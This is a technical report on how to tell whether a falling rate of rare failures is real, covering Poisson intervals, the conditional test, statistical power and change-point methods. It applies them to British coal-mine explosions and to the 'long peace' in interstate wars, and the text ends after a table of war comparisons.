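# Testing whether a falling rate of rare failures is real or sampling noise

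## How to compare two rates when events are few

When a type of failure occurs fewer times in a later period than in an earlier one, either it has become less frequent or the later period was lucky. Thousands of events are usually enough to tell which, but a dozen are not, because counts that small vary by several events even when the underlying process hasn't changed. This is an old problem in statistics, and it arises with mine explosions, wars, reactor accidents, airliner crashes, collisions of self-driving cars and misbehaviour by language models. Improvements in safety make it harder, because they leave fewer events with which to show that the rate has fallen.

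### Events, exposure and the Poisson model

An event is one occurrence of the failure under study. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for failure, measured in units such as years, flights, miles or conversations. The rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. A cohort is a group observed together and compared with an earlier or later group, such as a decade, a generation of aircraft or a software version. The rate ratio is the newer cohort's rate divided by the older cohort's, so a ratio below 1 means the rate fell.

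Raw counts mislead when exposure differs. *Breaking Hypothesis Testing for Failure Rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. Interruptions increased as Azure added machines, so it was unclear from the total alone whether the machines had become less reliable. Azure therefore adopted a rate, interruptions per hundred machine-years. Sometimes exposure must also include the chance of detecting an event. *Rare Event Statistics Applied to Fast Radio Bursts* (Vander Wiel, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2016) compares searches for brief flashes of radio waves from space. It measures exposure as observing time multiplied by the area of sky in view and by a factor for the telescope's sensitivity.

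The observed rate is only an estimate of a true rate that nobody sees. To connect the two one needs a model of how events arise, and the usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. If the true rate and the exposure together imply an average of μ events, the probability of observing exactly y events is

P(Y = y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!

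The mean μ determines the whole distribution of the count, and the variance equals μ. A cohort with μ = 5.5, for instance, has 8 or more events about 19% of the time and 3 or fewer about 20% of the time. Two cohorts with this same μ can easily look as if one is dangerous and the other safe.

Real events do not always fit the Poisson model. McGill University's *Course BIOS601* (2022), a set of epidemiology lecture notes, gives the example of yearly deaths in plane crashes. Because one crash kills many people at once, the number of crashes fits the model better than the number of deaths. Counts that vary more than the model allows are overdispersed. Overdispersion makes ordinary intervals too narrow, which matters for the GPT-5 models.

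### An exact interval for one count

Suppose an older cohort had 8 events and a newer one had 3, each over 10,000 hours of operation. The observed rates are 0.8 and 0.3 per thousand hours, so the rate ratio is 3/8 = 0.375, an observed fall of 62%.

Each count alone gives only a rough estimate of the underlying failure rate. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 3 ± 3.4 for the newer cohort, which puts the lower limit below zero, an impossible value for a count. An exact interval avoids this by using Poisson probabilities directly. The lower 95% limit is the expected count μ at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is 2.5%. The upper limit is the value of μ at which the probability of a count at least as low as the observed one is 2.5%. McGill University's notes, which trace the method to a 1936 paper by Garwood, include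 a table of these limits, with an interval of 3.45 to 15.76 for 8 events and 0.62 to 8.77 for 3 events. Dividing by the exposure gives intervals for the rates of about 0.35 to 1.58 and 0.06 to 0.88 per thousand hours.

Both intervals are wide and reach further above the count than below it. Their width depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the exposure needed to collect them. With 25 events, the upper limit is still more than twice the lower one, and with 400 events it is 22% higher.

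When no events occur, only an upper limit on the rate makes sense. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which equals 5% when μ = 2.996. So if no event occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For example, a thousand trials without a failure are compatible with any true failure rate up to roughly 0.3%. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% is in one tail. The two-sided table puts 2.5% in that tail and therefore gives 3.69 instead of 3.00.

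### The conditional test

The next step is to test whether the two true rates could be equal. The probability of seeing 8 events and then 3 depends on the common rate, which is unknown. In 1940, Przyborowski and Wilenski got around this problem by treating the total number of events as fixed and looking only at how it divides between the two cohorts.

The derivation takes four steps, and Pandey and colleagues set them out in full for the opposite case, a suspected rise.

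1. The older count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ_old × t_old, and the newer count one with mean λ_new × t_new, where λ is the true rate and t the exposure.
2. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is itself a Poisson count, and its mean is the sum of the two means.
3. The probability that j of the n events belong to the newer cohort, given the total n, is therefore the probability of j newer events times that of n − j older ones, divided by the probability of n events in all. The exponential terms cancel. What remains is a binomial distribution, the same as for n tosses of a coin, in which each event belongs to the newer cohort with probability p = λ_new t_new / (λ_old t_old + λ_new t_new).
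4. If the true rates are equal, λ cancels as well, and p = t_new / (t_old + t_new).

If the rate has not changed, the probability that each event falls in the newer cohort equals that cohort's share of the total exposure. This probability does not depend on the unknown rate. If the rate has fallen, the newer cohort should have a smaller share of the events than of the exposure.

The example has 11 events and equal exposures, so if the underlying rate has not changed, the chance that the newer cohort has 3 or fewer events is the same as the chance of 3 or fewer heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 2,048 equally likely sequences of tosses, 1 has no heads, 11 have one, 55 have two and 165 have three. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the newer cohort when the rate has not changed, is therefore 232/2048 = 0.113. An apparent fall of 62% or more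 would occur by chance in about one such comparison in nine.

A much less dramatic fall can be far better evidence. Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, work through a study of coronary heart disease, with 60 cases in 51,477.5 person-years among women who did not take hormones after the menopause and 30 cases in 54,308.7 person-years among women who did. The rate is 53% lower in the second group, a smaller difference than in the worked example, yet the conditional test gives a p-value below 0.001. (It rules out luck as a plausible explanation and leaves open what else distinguished the two groups of women.)

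The same test can be used for any rate ratio R, not just 1, by setting the newer cohort's expected share of events to R t_new / (t_old + R t_new). Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2024), in *Federated Epidemic Surveillance*, use this version to look for surges in hospital admissions that exceed a chosen growth threshold, such as 30%. The exact interval for the rate ratio consists of all the values of R that the test would not reject. To calculate it, one finds the exact binomial limits for the newer cohort's share and converts each limit s into a ratio with (s/(1 − s)) × (t_old/t_new). Here the share is 3 out of 11 and its limits are 0.060 and 0.610, which, with equal exposures, give a ratio between 0.06 and 1.56. The 11 events are therefore compatible with anything from a 94% fall to a 56% rise.

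The conditional test is conservative because counts are whole numbers, so its p-value moves in jumps. With 11 events in total, 2 events in the newer cohort give a p-value of 0.033 and 3 give 0.113. No value between these is possible, so a test meant to accept a 5% risk of a false claim actually has a 3.3% risk. Smaller counts widen this gap. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, calculate that the true risk is only 0.8% when each cohort has an average of two events. Their alternative does not fix the total number of events. It estimates the common rate from the pooled data and adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts at least as extreme as the observed pair. In an example from Przyborowski and Wilenski, one sample of clover seed contained no weed seeds and a second contained three. The conditional test gives a two-sided p-value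 of 0.25 for these counts, and the alternative gives 0.088. However, the alternative's risk of a false claim occasionally exceeds 5% slightly.

Gu and colleagues favour other remedies, including a likelihood ratio test and a test on the square roots of the counts. They also examine the "mid-p" correction, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 8 events against 3, these methods give p-values of 0.062, 0.068 and 0.073 respectively. None is below 0.05, so the choice of method does not change the conclusion in the worked example. When the choice does matter, the conditional test has the advantage that its risk of a false claim never exceeds the stated level, provided the Poisson model holds.

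A one-sided test counts only splits that favour the newer cohort, while a two-sided test allows for extreme splits in either direction, usually by doubling the smaller tail, which turns 0.113 into 0.227. The one-sided test suits someone who set out to learn whether a failure has become rarer, and the two-sided test suits someone who would have reported a rise with equal interest. Choosing between them after looking at the counts is a mistake. From here on, this report uses a one-sided test for a decline at the 5% level and two-sided 95% intervals. The test and the interval can disagree. With 10 older events and 3 newer ones, the one-sided p-value is 0.046 and the two-sided p-value is 0.092, so the test supports a claim of decline while the interval for the ratio still includes 1. Where the choice between one-sided and two-sided changes the conclusion, the report gives both results.

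### Overlapping intervals and non-significant results

Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as many people do, cannot replace the test. With 12 events against 3, the intervals are 6.20 to 20.96 and 0.62 to 8.77, which overlap, yet the conditional test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.018 and a two-sided one of 0.035. In the worked example the two methods happen to agree, because the intervals overlap between 3.45 and 8.77 and the test also finds no significant decline.

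Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the counts is significant at 5%, which is easiest to see with square roots. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2, whatever the mean. (The slope of the square root at μ is 1/(2√μ), and squaring this and multiplying by the variance μ gives 1/4.) Each 95% interval therefore extends about 0.98 to either side on the square-root scale, and two intervals separate only if the roots differ by more than 1.96. But the two errors are independent, so the older count is unlikely to be far above its true mean while the newer count is just as far below its own. The standard deviation of the difference is √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.71, not 1, and a gap of 1.39 is enough for a two-sided test at 5%. For counts of 12 and 3, the gap is 1.73, so the difference is significant even though the intervals overlap. Requiring the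 intervals to separate is in effect requiring a two-sided p-value below about 0.006.

The opposite mistake is to treat the older rate as if it had no error. The newer count of 3 lies outside the older cohort's interval of 3.45 to 15.76. If 8 were the known true mean, a count of 3 or fewer would have a probability of 0.042, and the fall would appear significant, but only because this calculation ignores the possibility that the older cohort was unlucky. The same mistake is easy to make with the rule of three. Four failures in a thousand older trials are a rate of 0.4%, and none in a thousand newer trials puts the newer rate below 0.3%. This may look like proof of a decline, but the conditional test gives a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level.

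One of the two rates can be treated as known if it rests on a great deal of data. McGill University's notes give an example from a 1989 newspaper story headlined "Leukemia rate triples near nuke plant". Among young children born near the Douglas Point nuclear station in Ontario, there were 2 cases of leukaemia, against 0.57 expected from province-wide rates. The headline was based on the ratio of 3.5, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.4 to 12.7, and the probability of 2 or more cases by chance is 0.11. Near a second station, Pickering, there were 18 cases against an expected 12.8, a ratio of 1.4 with an interval of 0.8 to 2.2. The newspaper left this much more precise result to the last paragraph.

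Neither station's figures establish a raised rate. The Douglas Point figures do not establish a normal rate either, since they are compatible with a twelvefold excess. A non-significant result means that the data do not exclude equal rates, and small data sets exclude very little. If the true rate in the worked example halved, from a mean of 8 to a mean of 4, the conditional test would detect the decline only about 22% of the time, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the rate had not fallen.

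Showing that a rate has stayed the same is harder than showing a large fall. It requires positive evidence, namely an interval for the ratio of the two rates that lies close to 1 on both sides. If "the same" means within a factor of 1.25 either way, this takes about 154 events in each cohort, and that is enough only if the two observed rates are equal.

### How many events a claim of decline requires

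The best result a newer cohort can have is zero events. If both cohorts have equal exposure and the underlying rate has not changed, the probability that all n events fall in the older cohort is (1/2)^n, which is 0.0625 for n = 4 and 0.031 for n = 5. Even with no events in the newer cohort, the older cohort therefore needs at least 5 events for a decline to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, and at least 6 in a two-sided test. Four failures last year and none this year would not be significant, even if the failure rate really fell. Each event in the newer cohort raises the number needed in the older one.

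| Events in newer cohort | Fewest older events, one-sided 5% | Fewest older events, two-sided 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 15 |

These numbers are for equal exposure. If the newer cohort has only a third of the older one's exposure, which is common soon after a new product appears, having no events in the newer cohort is much weaker evidence of a lower rate. Even if the rate had not changed, each event would have a 3/4 chance of falling in the older cohort, so 11 older events are needed instead of 5.

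A decline can therefore be claimed only some time after it happens. If the older cohort had 8 events in 8 years and the failure then became impossible, the p-value after t further years without an event would be (8/(8 + t))^8, which drops to 5% when t reaches 3.6 years. If the old rate were known to be exactly one a year, the rule of three would give 3.0 years. The wait is about seven months longer because the old rate has to be estimated from only 8 events.

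Uncertainty in the rate also affects planning, as Vander Wiel and colleagues show for telescope time. Based on four radio bursts in 551.9 hours, a 95% chance of another burst requires 413 more hours if the rate is treated as exact, and 550 if its uncertainty is included. Later observations brought the total to ten bursts in 2,786.5 hours, a much lower rate, which raised the requirement to 937 hours. Going 413 hours without a burst would therefore have been weaker evidence of a change than it first appeared.

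An observer who recalculates the p-value every month and stops at the first significant result has a more than 5% chance of making a false claim, a problem that comes up again with self-driving cars. The calculation also assumes that the boundary between the cohorts was set in advance. That assumption fails if the date was chosen by looking for where events become less frequent, an issue that arises with the record of coal-mine explosions.

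Total disappearance is the easy case. For partial declines the relevant quantity is power, the probability that the test detects a fall of a stated size if the fall is real, and the square roots give a quick formula for it. Let N be the expected number of older events and r the true rate ratio, with equal exposure, so that the newer cohort expects rN events. The expected gap between the square roots is √N − √(rN) = √N (1 − √r), and its standard deviation is 1/√2. A one-sided test at level α finds a decline when the gap exceeds z_α/√2, where z_α is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. To clear this threshold with power 1 − β, the expected gap must lie a further z_β/√2 above it. Setting √N (1 − √r) equal to (z_α + z_β)/√2 and solving for N gives

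N = (z_α + z_β)² / [2 (1 − √r)²]

For a 5% test with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. Detecting a halving (r = 0.5) then requires about 36 events in the older cohort, with about 18 expected in the newer one. The table compares the formula with the exact power of the conditional test. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculated the first two exact figures in steps of several events, so these are rounded up. The third comes from summing the Poisson probabilities directly.

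| True fall | Older events, formula, one-sided | Older events, formula, two-sided | Older events, exact conditional test, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 277 | 352 | 290 |
| 50% | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| 90% | 7 (poor approximation) | 8 (poor approximation) | 9 to 10 |

The formula works well for modest falls but poorly for very large ones. When the rate falls by 90%, the expected count in the newer cohort is below one, and the square root of a count that is nearly always 0 or 1 is far from normally distributed. A study planned around 7 events in the older cohort would detect the fall 64% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Gu and colleagues give a refined version that adds 3/8 to each count before taking the root, which yields about 288, 41 and 10 for the three rows. Pena (2012) notes that sample sizes from the conditional test guarantee the power but use more units than necessary, whereas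 those from a normal approximation are smaller but may give slightly less power than intended.

In the table, the number of failures needed to detect a fall rises steeply as the fall gets smaller. Most real improvements in safety are smaller than 90%, and a fall of 20%, which might be well worth having, can't be detected without hundreds of failures.

All these requirements are numbers of events, and exposure matters only through the events it produces. If the older cohort took 10 years to accumulate 36 events, a newer one with half the rate would be expected to have 18 events in 10 years. It would need 20 years to reach 36 and estimate its rate with the same relative precision. Each time the rate halves, the mileage, flights or conversations needed for a given relative precision double.

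Extra exposure in the newer cohort can only partly make up for having few events in the older one. If the newer cohort has k times the older one's exposure, the formula for N is multiplied by (1 + 1/k)/2. Doubling the newer exposure cuts the number of older events needed to detect a halving from 36 to 27, and no amount of it cuts the number below 18. In the worked example, suppose the older cohort's 8 events are all there will ever be, and the newer cohort runs until its rate is known to be exactly half the older cohort's observed rate. The p-value is then the chance of 8 or more older events when the true mean was 4. That chance is 0.051, just short of significance, and further exposure in the newer cohort won't lower it.

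## Coal-mine explosions in Britain, and the date of a decline

The conditional test requires a boundary between the cohorts that was chosen without looking at the events. The record of explosions in British coal mines has no such boundary. Explosions became much rarer at some point in the late nineteenth century, and statisticians have used the record for decades as an exercise in estimating the date of the change.

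In 1952 Maguire, Pearson and Wynn published the intervals, in days, between explosions that killed more than ten men, from December 1875 to May 1951. Jarrett corrected this series in 1979 and extended it in both directions. The longer version, reproduced in the R Project's *Data on UK coal mining disasters*, has 191 explosions with ten or more deaths, from 15 March 1851 to 22 March 1962. Raftery and Akman made further corrections in 1986, and in 1992 Carlin, Gelfand and Smith analysed the yearly counts, which are available in Reed College's *British Coal Mine Disasters*. Unless another source is given, the calculations below start from those counts.

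The first four decades, beginning with 1851–1860, had 31, 33, 35 and 26 explosions. The next seven had 10, 13, 5, 7, 16, 11 and 3, and there was one more in 1961–1962. Exposure here is measured in years, and the series doesn't include the number of miners or the tonnage of coal, so fewer explosions per year does not necessarily mean less danger to each miner.

### Three tests on a single series

A test for decline can use the gaps between explosions. Under the Poisson model with a constant rate, the gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution, so the probability that a gap exceeds t days is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean gap. About 63% of gaps are shorter than the mean. Mintz (1956), in *A Methodological Note on Time Intervals Between Consecutive Accidents*, warned that an excess of short gaps is therefore evidence of accident proneness only if it is larger than the theory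 predicts. Long gaps also occur by chance. In the early decades the mean gap was about 115 days, and at that rate one gap in twenty exceeds 345 days. There were no explosions in 1855, 1859 or 1864, but no lasting improvement followed any of those years.

It is safer to average many gaps, and the list of explosions can be split at its middle without looking at the dates. The first 95 explosions took about 29 years and the other 96 about 82 years, so the mean gap rose from roughly 111 days to 313, a ratio of 2.8. If the rate were constant, this ratio would follow an F distribution (the standard distribution for such ratios) and would exceed 1.27 only 5% of the time.

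The Laplace test uses the dates of the events instead. Given that n events occurred in a period of length T, and that the rate was constant, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. The average date then has mean T/2 and standard deviation T/√(12n). The test statistic is

U = (average event time − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

and it is approximately standard normal when the rate is constant. A large negative value means that the events are concentrated early. With each explosion placed in the middle of its year, the average time is 38.0 years after the start of 1851, whereas the midpoint of the 112 years is 56. The standard deviation is 112/√2292 = 2.34 years, so U = −7.7. The probability of a value this low by chance is below one in a hundred trillion.

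Poisson regression adds an estimate of how fast the rate fell. It assumes that the expected count μ_i in year i follows

log μ_i = α + β × i

so that the rate changes by the same percentage every year. The best-fitting β is −0.0184, with a standard error of 0.0025. That is a fall of 1.8% a year, with an interval of 1.3% to 2.3%, and it takes the expected count from about 4.0 a year in 1851 to 0.5 in 1962. The ratio of β to its standard error is −7.4, close to the Laplace result. This agreement is no coincidence, since the Laplace test is a simplified test of whether β is zero in this same model.

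All three tests decisively reject a constant rate. None of them gives a date for the decline, and the regression assumes that it was gradual.

### Two rates and an unknown date

The change-point model instead assumes that the rate was constant until some date, then moved at once to a new level and stayed there. *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process* (Akman and Raftery, 1986) gives tests and intervals for the date of the change and the rates before and after it.

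To estimate the date from yearly counts, one tries every possible year in turn. Suppose the old rate lasted through year k, let S_k be the number of explosions up to then, and let S be the total over all n years. The best estimates of the two rates are the observed ones, S_k/k and (S − S_k)/(n − k). Boudjellaba, MacGibbon and Sawyer (2000), in *On Exact Inference for Change in a Poisson Sequence*, show that inserting them into the Poisson probabilities gives, apart from a constant, the log-likelihood

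S_k log(S_k/k) + (S − S_k) log((S − S_k)/(n − k))

The value of k that maximises this expression is the maximum likelihood estimate of the date. Here it is 1891, with 127 explosions in the 41 years up to then and 64 in the 71 years after. The table shows how well other years fit.

| Last year at the old rate | Old rate per year | New rate per year | Likelihood relative to 1891 |
|---|---|---|---|
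| 1885 | 3.23 | 1.01 | 0.03 |
| 1886 | 3.25 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 1887 | 3.22 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 1888 | 3.16 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 1889 | 3.15 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 1890 | 3.13 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 1891 | 3.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1892 | 3.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 1893 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 1894 | 2.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 1895 | 2.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 1896 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

The likelihood declines unevenly on either side of its peak. It drops at 1888, a year with only one explosion, and rises again at 1896, a year with three. Siegmund (1987), in *Confidence Sets in Change-Point Problems*, points out that a set of plausible dates can therefore have gaps.

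A Bayesian analysis turns the same information into a probability for each date. One starts with a prior distribution for the date and the rates, and for each date averages the likelihood over all possible values of the two rates. If every date and every rate is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the old rate ended with year k is proportional to

[S_k! / k^(S_k + 1)] × [(S − S_k)! / (n − k)^(S − S_k + 1)]

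This gives 1891 a probability of about 23%, 1890 about 18% and 1889 about 15%. The seven years from 1886 to 1892 together have about 90%.

The published estimates of the date fall within this range. Galeano (2004), in *Use of cumulative sums for detection of changepoints in the rate parameter*, reports that Raftery and Akman put the most probable change between the 124th and 125th explosions, both in 1890, and that Carlin and colleagues put it around the 127th, the last of 1891. Galeano's method agrees with Raftery and Akman. His 95% interval runs from the 117th explosion (1886) to the 131st (1895).

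He estimates a mean gap of 115 days before the change and 392 days after it, or 3.2 and 0.93 explosions a year. His interval for the earlier mean is 97 to 138 days. His interval for the later mean, 331 to 471 days, is too narrow. Its width would be right for 124 gaps, but only 67 explosions came after the change. With 67 gaps, the interval should run from about 312 to 505 days.

The size of the fall is much more certain than its date. With the boundary at the end of 1891, the rate ratio is 0.29 (interval about 0.21 to 0.40), and the table shows that moving the boundary by a few years barely changes either rate. A single-rate model fits neither period. Holloway (2013), in *On the environmental valuation of catastrophe*, obtains 1.70 a year from such a model, with a variance of only 0.02, so the estimate looks precise but is far from both rates.

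More years of data after 1962 would hardly improve the estimate of the date, because years far from the change carry little information about when it happened. Boudjellaba and colleagues calculate the error in the estimated year for a long record in which the rate drops from 3 a year to 1, which is close to the mining case. The estimate is correct 46% of the time, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the error are five years too early and three years too late.

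### The correction for searching over dates

It would be easy to take the best-fitting year, divide the record there and apply the conditional test. The resulting p-value would be wrong, because a boundary placed where events thin out puts the quiet stretch in the newer cohort by construction. Even a record with a constant rate has quiet stretches, and a search over all dates will find the most favourable one. (Wars invite the same mistake, with 1945 as the tempting date.)

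Galeano's method allows the size of this error to be calculated. After the i-th of n events he compares the share of the total time that has passed with the share of the events that have occurred:

D_i = √n × (x_i/x_n − i/n)

where x_i is the time of the i-th event. If the rate is constant, D wanders around zero and returns to zero at the end, and for large n it follows a well-studied random path called a Brownian bridge. Halfway through the events its standard deviation is 1/2. Someone who chose the middle event in advance would therefore reject a constant rate, in a two-sided 5% test, when D there was more than 0.98 from zero. But the path goes beyond 0.98 *somewhere* in about 29% of records with no change at all. The threshold has to rise to 1.358 to bring the risk of a false claim back to 5%.

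The largest value for the mine explosions is 4.152, at the 124th event. By then, 65% of the explosions had happened in about the first 35% of the period. The decline easily passes the stricter test.

The likelihood can serve as the test statistic instead, but it needs its own correction. The usual theory compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. Cunen, Hermansen and Hjort (2017), in *Confidence distributions for change-points and regime shifts*, explain that this theory applies to quantities that vary smoothly, which the date of a change does not, and they resort to simulation. Boudjellaba and colleagues calculate the exact distribution without simulation, by a method that goes back to Worsley:

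1. Fix the total number of events, as in the conditional test.
2. If the rate is constant and m events occurred in the first k + 1 years, each of them fell in the first k years with probability k/(k + 1). The count after k years is therefore binomial.
3. Use these binomial probabilities to move through the record year by year, keeping only the sequences of counts for which the statistic has stayed below a chosen limit.
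4. The probability that remains at the end is the chance that no date at all would have exceeded the limit. The p-value is 1 minus this probability when the limit is the largest value observed.

A cruder correction multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of dates tried. It usually overcorrects, because neighbouring dates give nearly the same comparison, but it can be done by hand. For the boundary at the end of 1891, the ordinary p-value is below 10^(−16), and multiplying it by the 111 possible year-ends still gives a value below 10^(−14).

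The correction matters more for a possible second decline. There were 60 explosions in the 56 years from 1892 to 1947 and only 4 in the next 15 years. The conditional test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.001, but nobody had chosen 1947 in advance, and multiplying by the 70 possible dates raises the p-value to 0.075. Galeano's statistic for the explosions after the 124th peaks at 1.110 at the 186th explosion, in 1947. This peak is below his threshold and corresponds to a p-value of about 0.17, which is higher than 0.075 partly because his statistic is insensitive to changes near the end of a record.

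Published analyses disagree about this second decline. According to Galeano, Green (1995) favoured a model with two changes, the second around the 182nd explosion, which was the last one in 1942. Yang and Kuo (2001) found one change or two, depending on how they calculated the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. The evidence for a second decline is suggestive at best, though every method clearly supports the first.

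### How soon the decline could have been established

Suppose a mines inspector had somehow known that the rate might have changed at the end of 1891, and had applied the conditional test at the end of each following year. The older cohort has 127 explosions in 41 years. At that rate there would have been about nine explosions from 1892 to 1894, but there was one in each year. The one-sided p-value is 0.19 after the first year, 0.058 after the second and 0.020 after the third, so the inspector could have claimed a decline at the end of 1894, three years after it happened.

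If the boundary is set a year earlier, as Raftery and Akman's estimate suggests, the one-sided p-value also falls below 5% after three years, to 0.049. The two-sided value is then 0.098, and falls below 5% after a fourth year.

Three years is short because the fall was so large and the older rate was so well known. With 127 older events, the square-root formula for power gives about two and a half years as the time needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 71% fall, and nearly seven years for a 50% fall.

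A real inspector would not have known the date of the decline. If he had tested every year-end since 1851 as a possible boundary and multiplied each p-value by the number of dates, no boundary would have been significant at the 5% level until the end of 1898. By then there had been 7 explosions in 7 years, against about 20 expected if the rate had not changed, and the p-value of 0.0005 becomes 0.025 when multiplied by 47 dates. Not knowing the date therefore lengthens the delay in detecting the decline from three years to seven. Even seven years is somewhat optimistic, because the calculation doesn't correct for repeating the test every year.

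### A step or a slope

*Coal Mine Disaster Data*, a 2020 description of the series, notes that one cannot tell by eye whether the fall was abrupt or gradual. In *A Log-Linear Model for a Poisson Process Change Point*, Loader (1992) uses likelihood ratio tests to decide whether to model a series with a step, a steady trend or both.

The step fits the yearly counts better than the steady percentage decline of the Poisson regression. The observed counts are about 90 times as probable under the best step as under the best trend. Fitting the step's date adds one parameter, but the standard penalties for that are much smaller than a factor of 90. The Laplace test, applied separately to the years before and after the end of 1891, gives U = −0.6 and U = −1.0, so neither period shows a clear trend. A decline spread evenly over the whole century should have produced a clear trend in both.

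The change may still have been gradual. In one gradual model, the rate was 3.2 a year until the end of 1883, fell in a straight line over the next twelve years, and stayed at 0.9 from 1896. The observed counts are about twice as probable under this model as under the best step. The gradual model has one more adjustable quantity, so the difference is no reason to prefer it. But the counts cannot distinguish a change within a single year from one that took a decade, so a single date for the decline may only mark the midpoint of a gradual fall.

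The proposed causes all date from those years. *Coal Mine Disaster Data* (2020) credits Raftery and Akman with proposing two of them: a sharp drop in labour productivity at the end of the 1880s, which may have reduced the opportunity for disasters, and the formation of the Miners' Federation, a trade union, in late 1889. Lancaster University's *Yearly Coal Mining Disasters* (2022) cites the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887, in force from 1 January 1888, and connects it with rules on ventilation and the storage of explosives.

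The statistics are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A change at the end of 1887, when the Act took effect, has 0.42 times the likelihood of the best date, and a change at the end of 1889, just after the union was formed, has 0.61 times. Either cause could also have taken years to have its full effect. If the productivity explanation is right, and less mining activity meant fewer chances for an explosion, then part of the decline came from lower exposure, and the rate per unit of exposure fell by less than 71%.

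## Large wars between states since 1945, and how long a quiet period must last

The proposed date for a fall in the rate of large wars between states is 1945, when the Second World War ended. No war of similar size has followed. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades since 1945 the "long peace". He meant that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war, and he acknowledged the many smaller wars of the period, as Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm*. Steven Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* later made the long peace part of a wider argument that violence has declined. The objection is that very large wars have always been rare, so several decades without one may be luck.

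### A model in which nothing changes

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested this objection in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and explained the test further in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). His data come from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of conflicts, and cover 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Each war caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, not counting civilians. On average, a new war began every 1.91 years.

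The model goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, who argued in the 1940s that wars begin according to a Poisson process and that their sizes follow a power law. In a power law, the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum size. Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, of which there are 51. The probability that one of these wars has more than x deaths is then

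P(X > x) = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

Each tenfold increase in size multiplies this probability by 10^(−0.53), or about 0.3. So about three in ten of the wars with more than 10,000 battle deaths have more than 100,000, and about three in ten of those have more than a million. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous events are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. When α is below 2, the distribution has no finite mean. The average size of the observed wars never settles, because sooner or later a new war is far larger than the earlier ones.

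Averages of real war deaths behave in much this way. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, uses a list of 570 wars, including civil wars, with a mean of about 80,000 battle deaths. About 9% of the wars exceed that mean, and the Second World War, with about 16.6 million battle deaths, accounts for more than a third of the total. Deaths per decade are a poor measure of whether war has declined, because a single war can decide the result. Counting the wars above a fixed size avoids this problem, because each war then counts once, however large it is.

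Both of Richardson's patterns fit the 95 wars. Tests of the power law and of the gaps between wars give p-values of 0.78 and 0.13, so neither departure from the model is significant. With so few wars, this is only modest support for the model.

Clauset then simulates alternative histories. He keeps the actual starting years of the 95 wars and gives each war a size drawn at random from the 95 observed sizes, so that a war in 1850 and a war in 1990 have the same chance of being large. The model is stationary, which means that the process producing the wars doesn't change over time. He defines a large war as one in the top quarter of the record, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. By that definition there were 19 large wars in 1823–1939, of which 10 began in 1914–1939, and 5 in 1940–2003. (The Second World War belongs to the older period because it began in 1939.)

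In the simulated histories, 62.2% had a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. A quiet period like the one after 1940 is therefore normal under a model with no change. Even the violence of 1914–1939 was not extraordinary, since 10.7% of the histories had ten or more large wars within 27 years.

### A quiet period somewhere, or this one

The 62.2% is the probability of finding a period this quiet anywhere in the record. With 24 large wars in 181 years, a constant rate implies about 8.5 in any given 64 years. The Poisson probability of five or fewer in a 64-year period fixed in advance is therefore about 15%. The probability is much higher when the period can start in any year, just as a chance decline in mine explosions was much easier to find when the search covered all possible dates.

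The appropriate probability depends on how the period was chosen. Believers in the long peace have reasons for starting in 1945 that don't depend on counting wars, including nuclear weapons and the United Nations. But Gaddis named the long peace only after four decades of quiet, and nobody would be debating 1945 if another world war had broken out in 1960. The relevant probability is therefore between 0.15 and 0.62, and neither is low enough to reject a constant rate.

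There is also an objection to the simulations themselves. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), Spagat and Pinker argued in an exchange in the magazine *Significance* that one cannot conclude that nothing changed without directly comparing the periods before and after the war. The conditional test makes this comparison, but its result depends almost entirely on which older period is chosen.

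| Older period | Large wars | Years | Expected in 1940–2003 if the rate had not changed | One-sided p-value for the 5 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 117 | 10.4 | 0.10 |
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 91 | 6.3 | 0.45 |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 26 | 24.6 | 0.003 |

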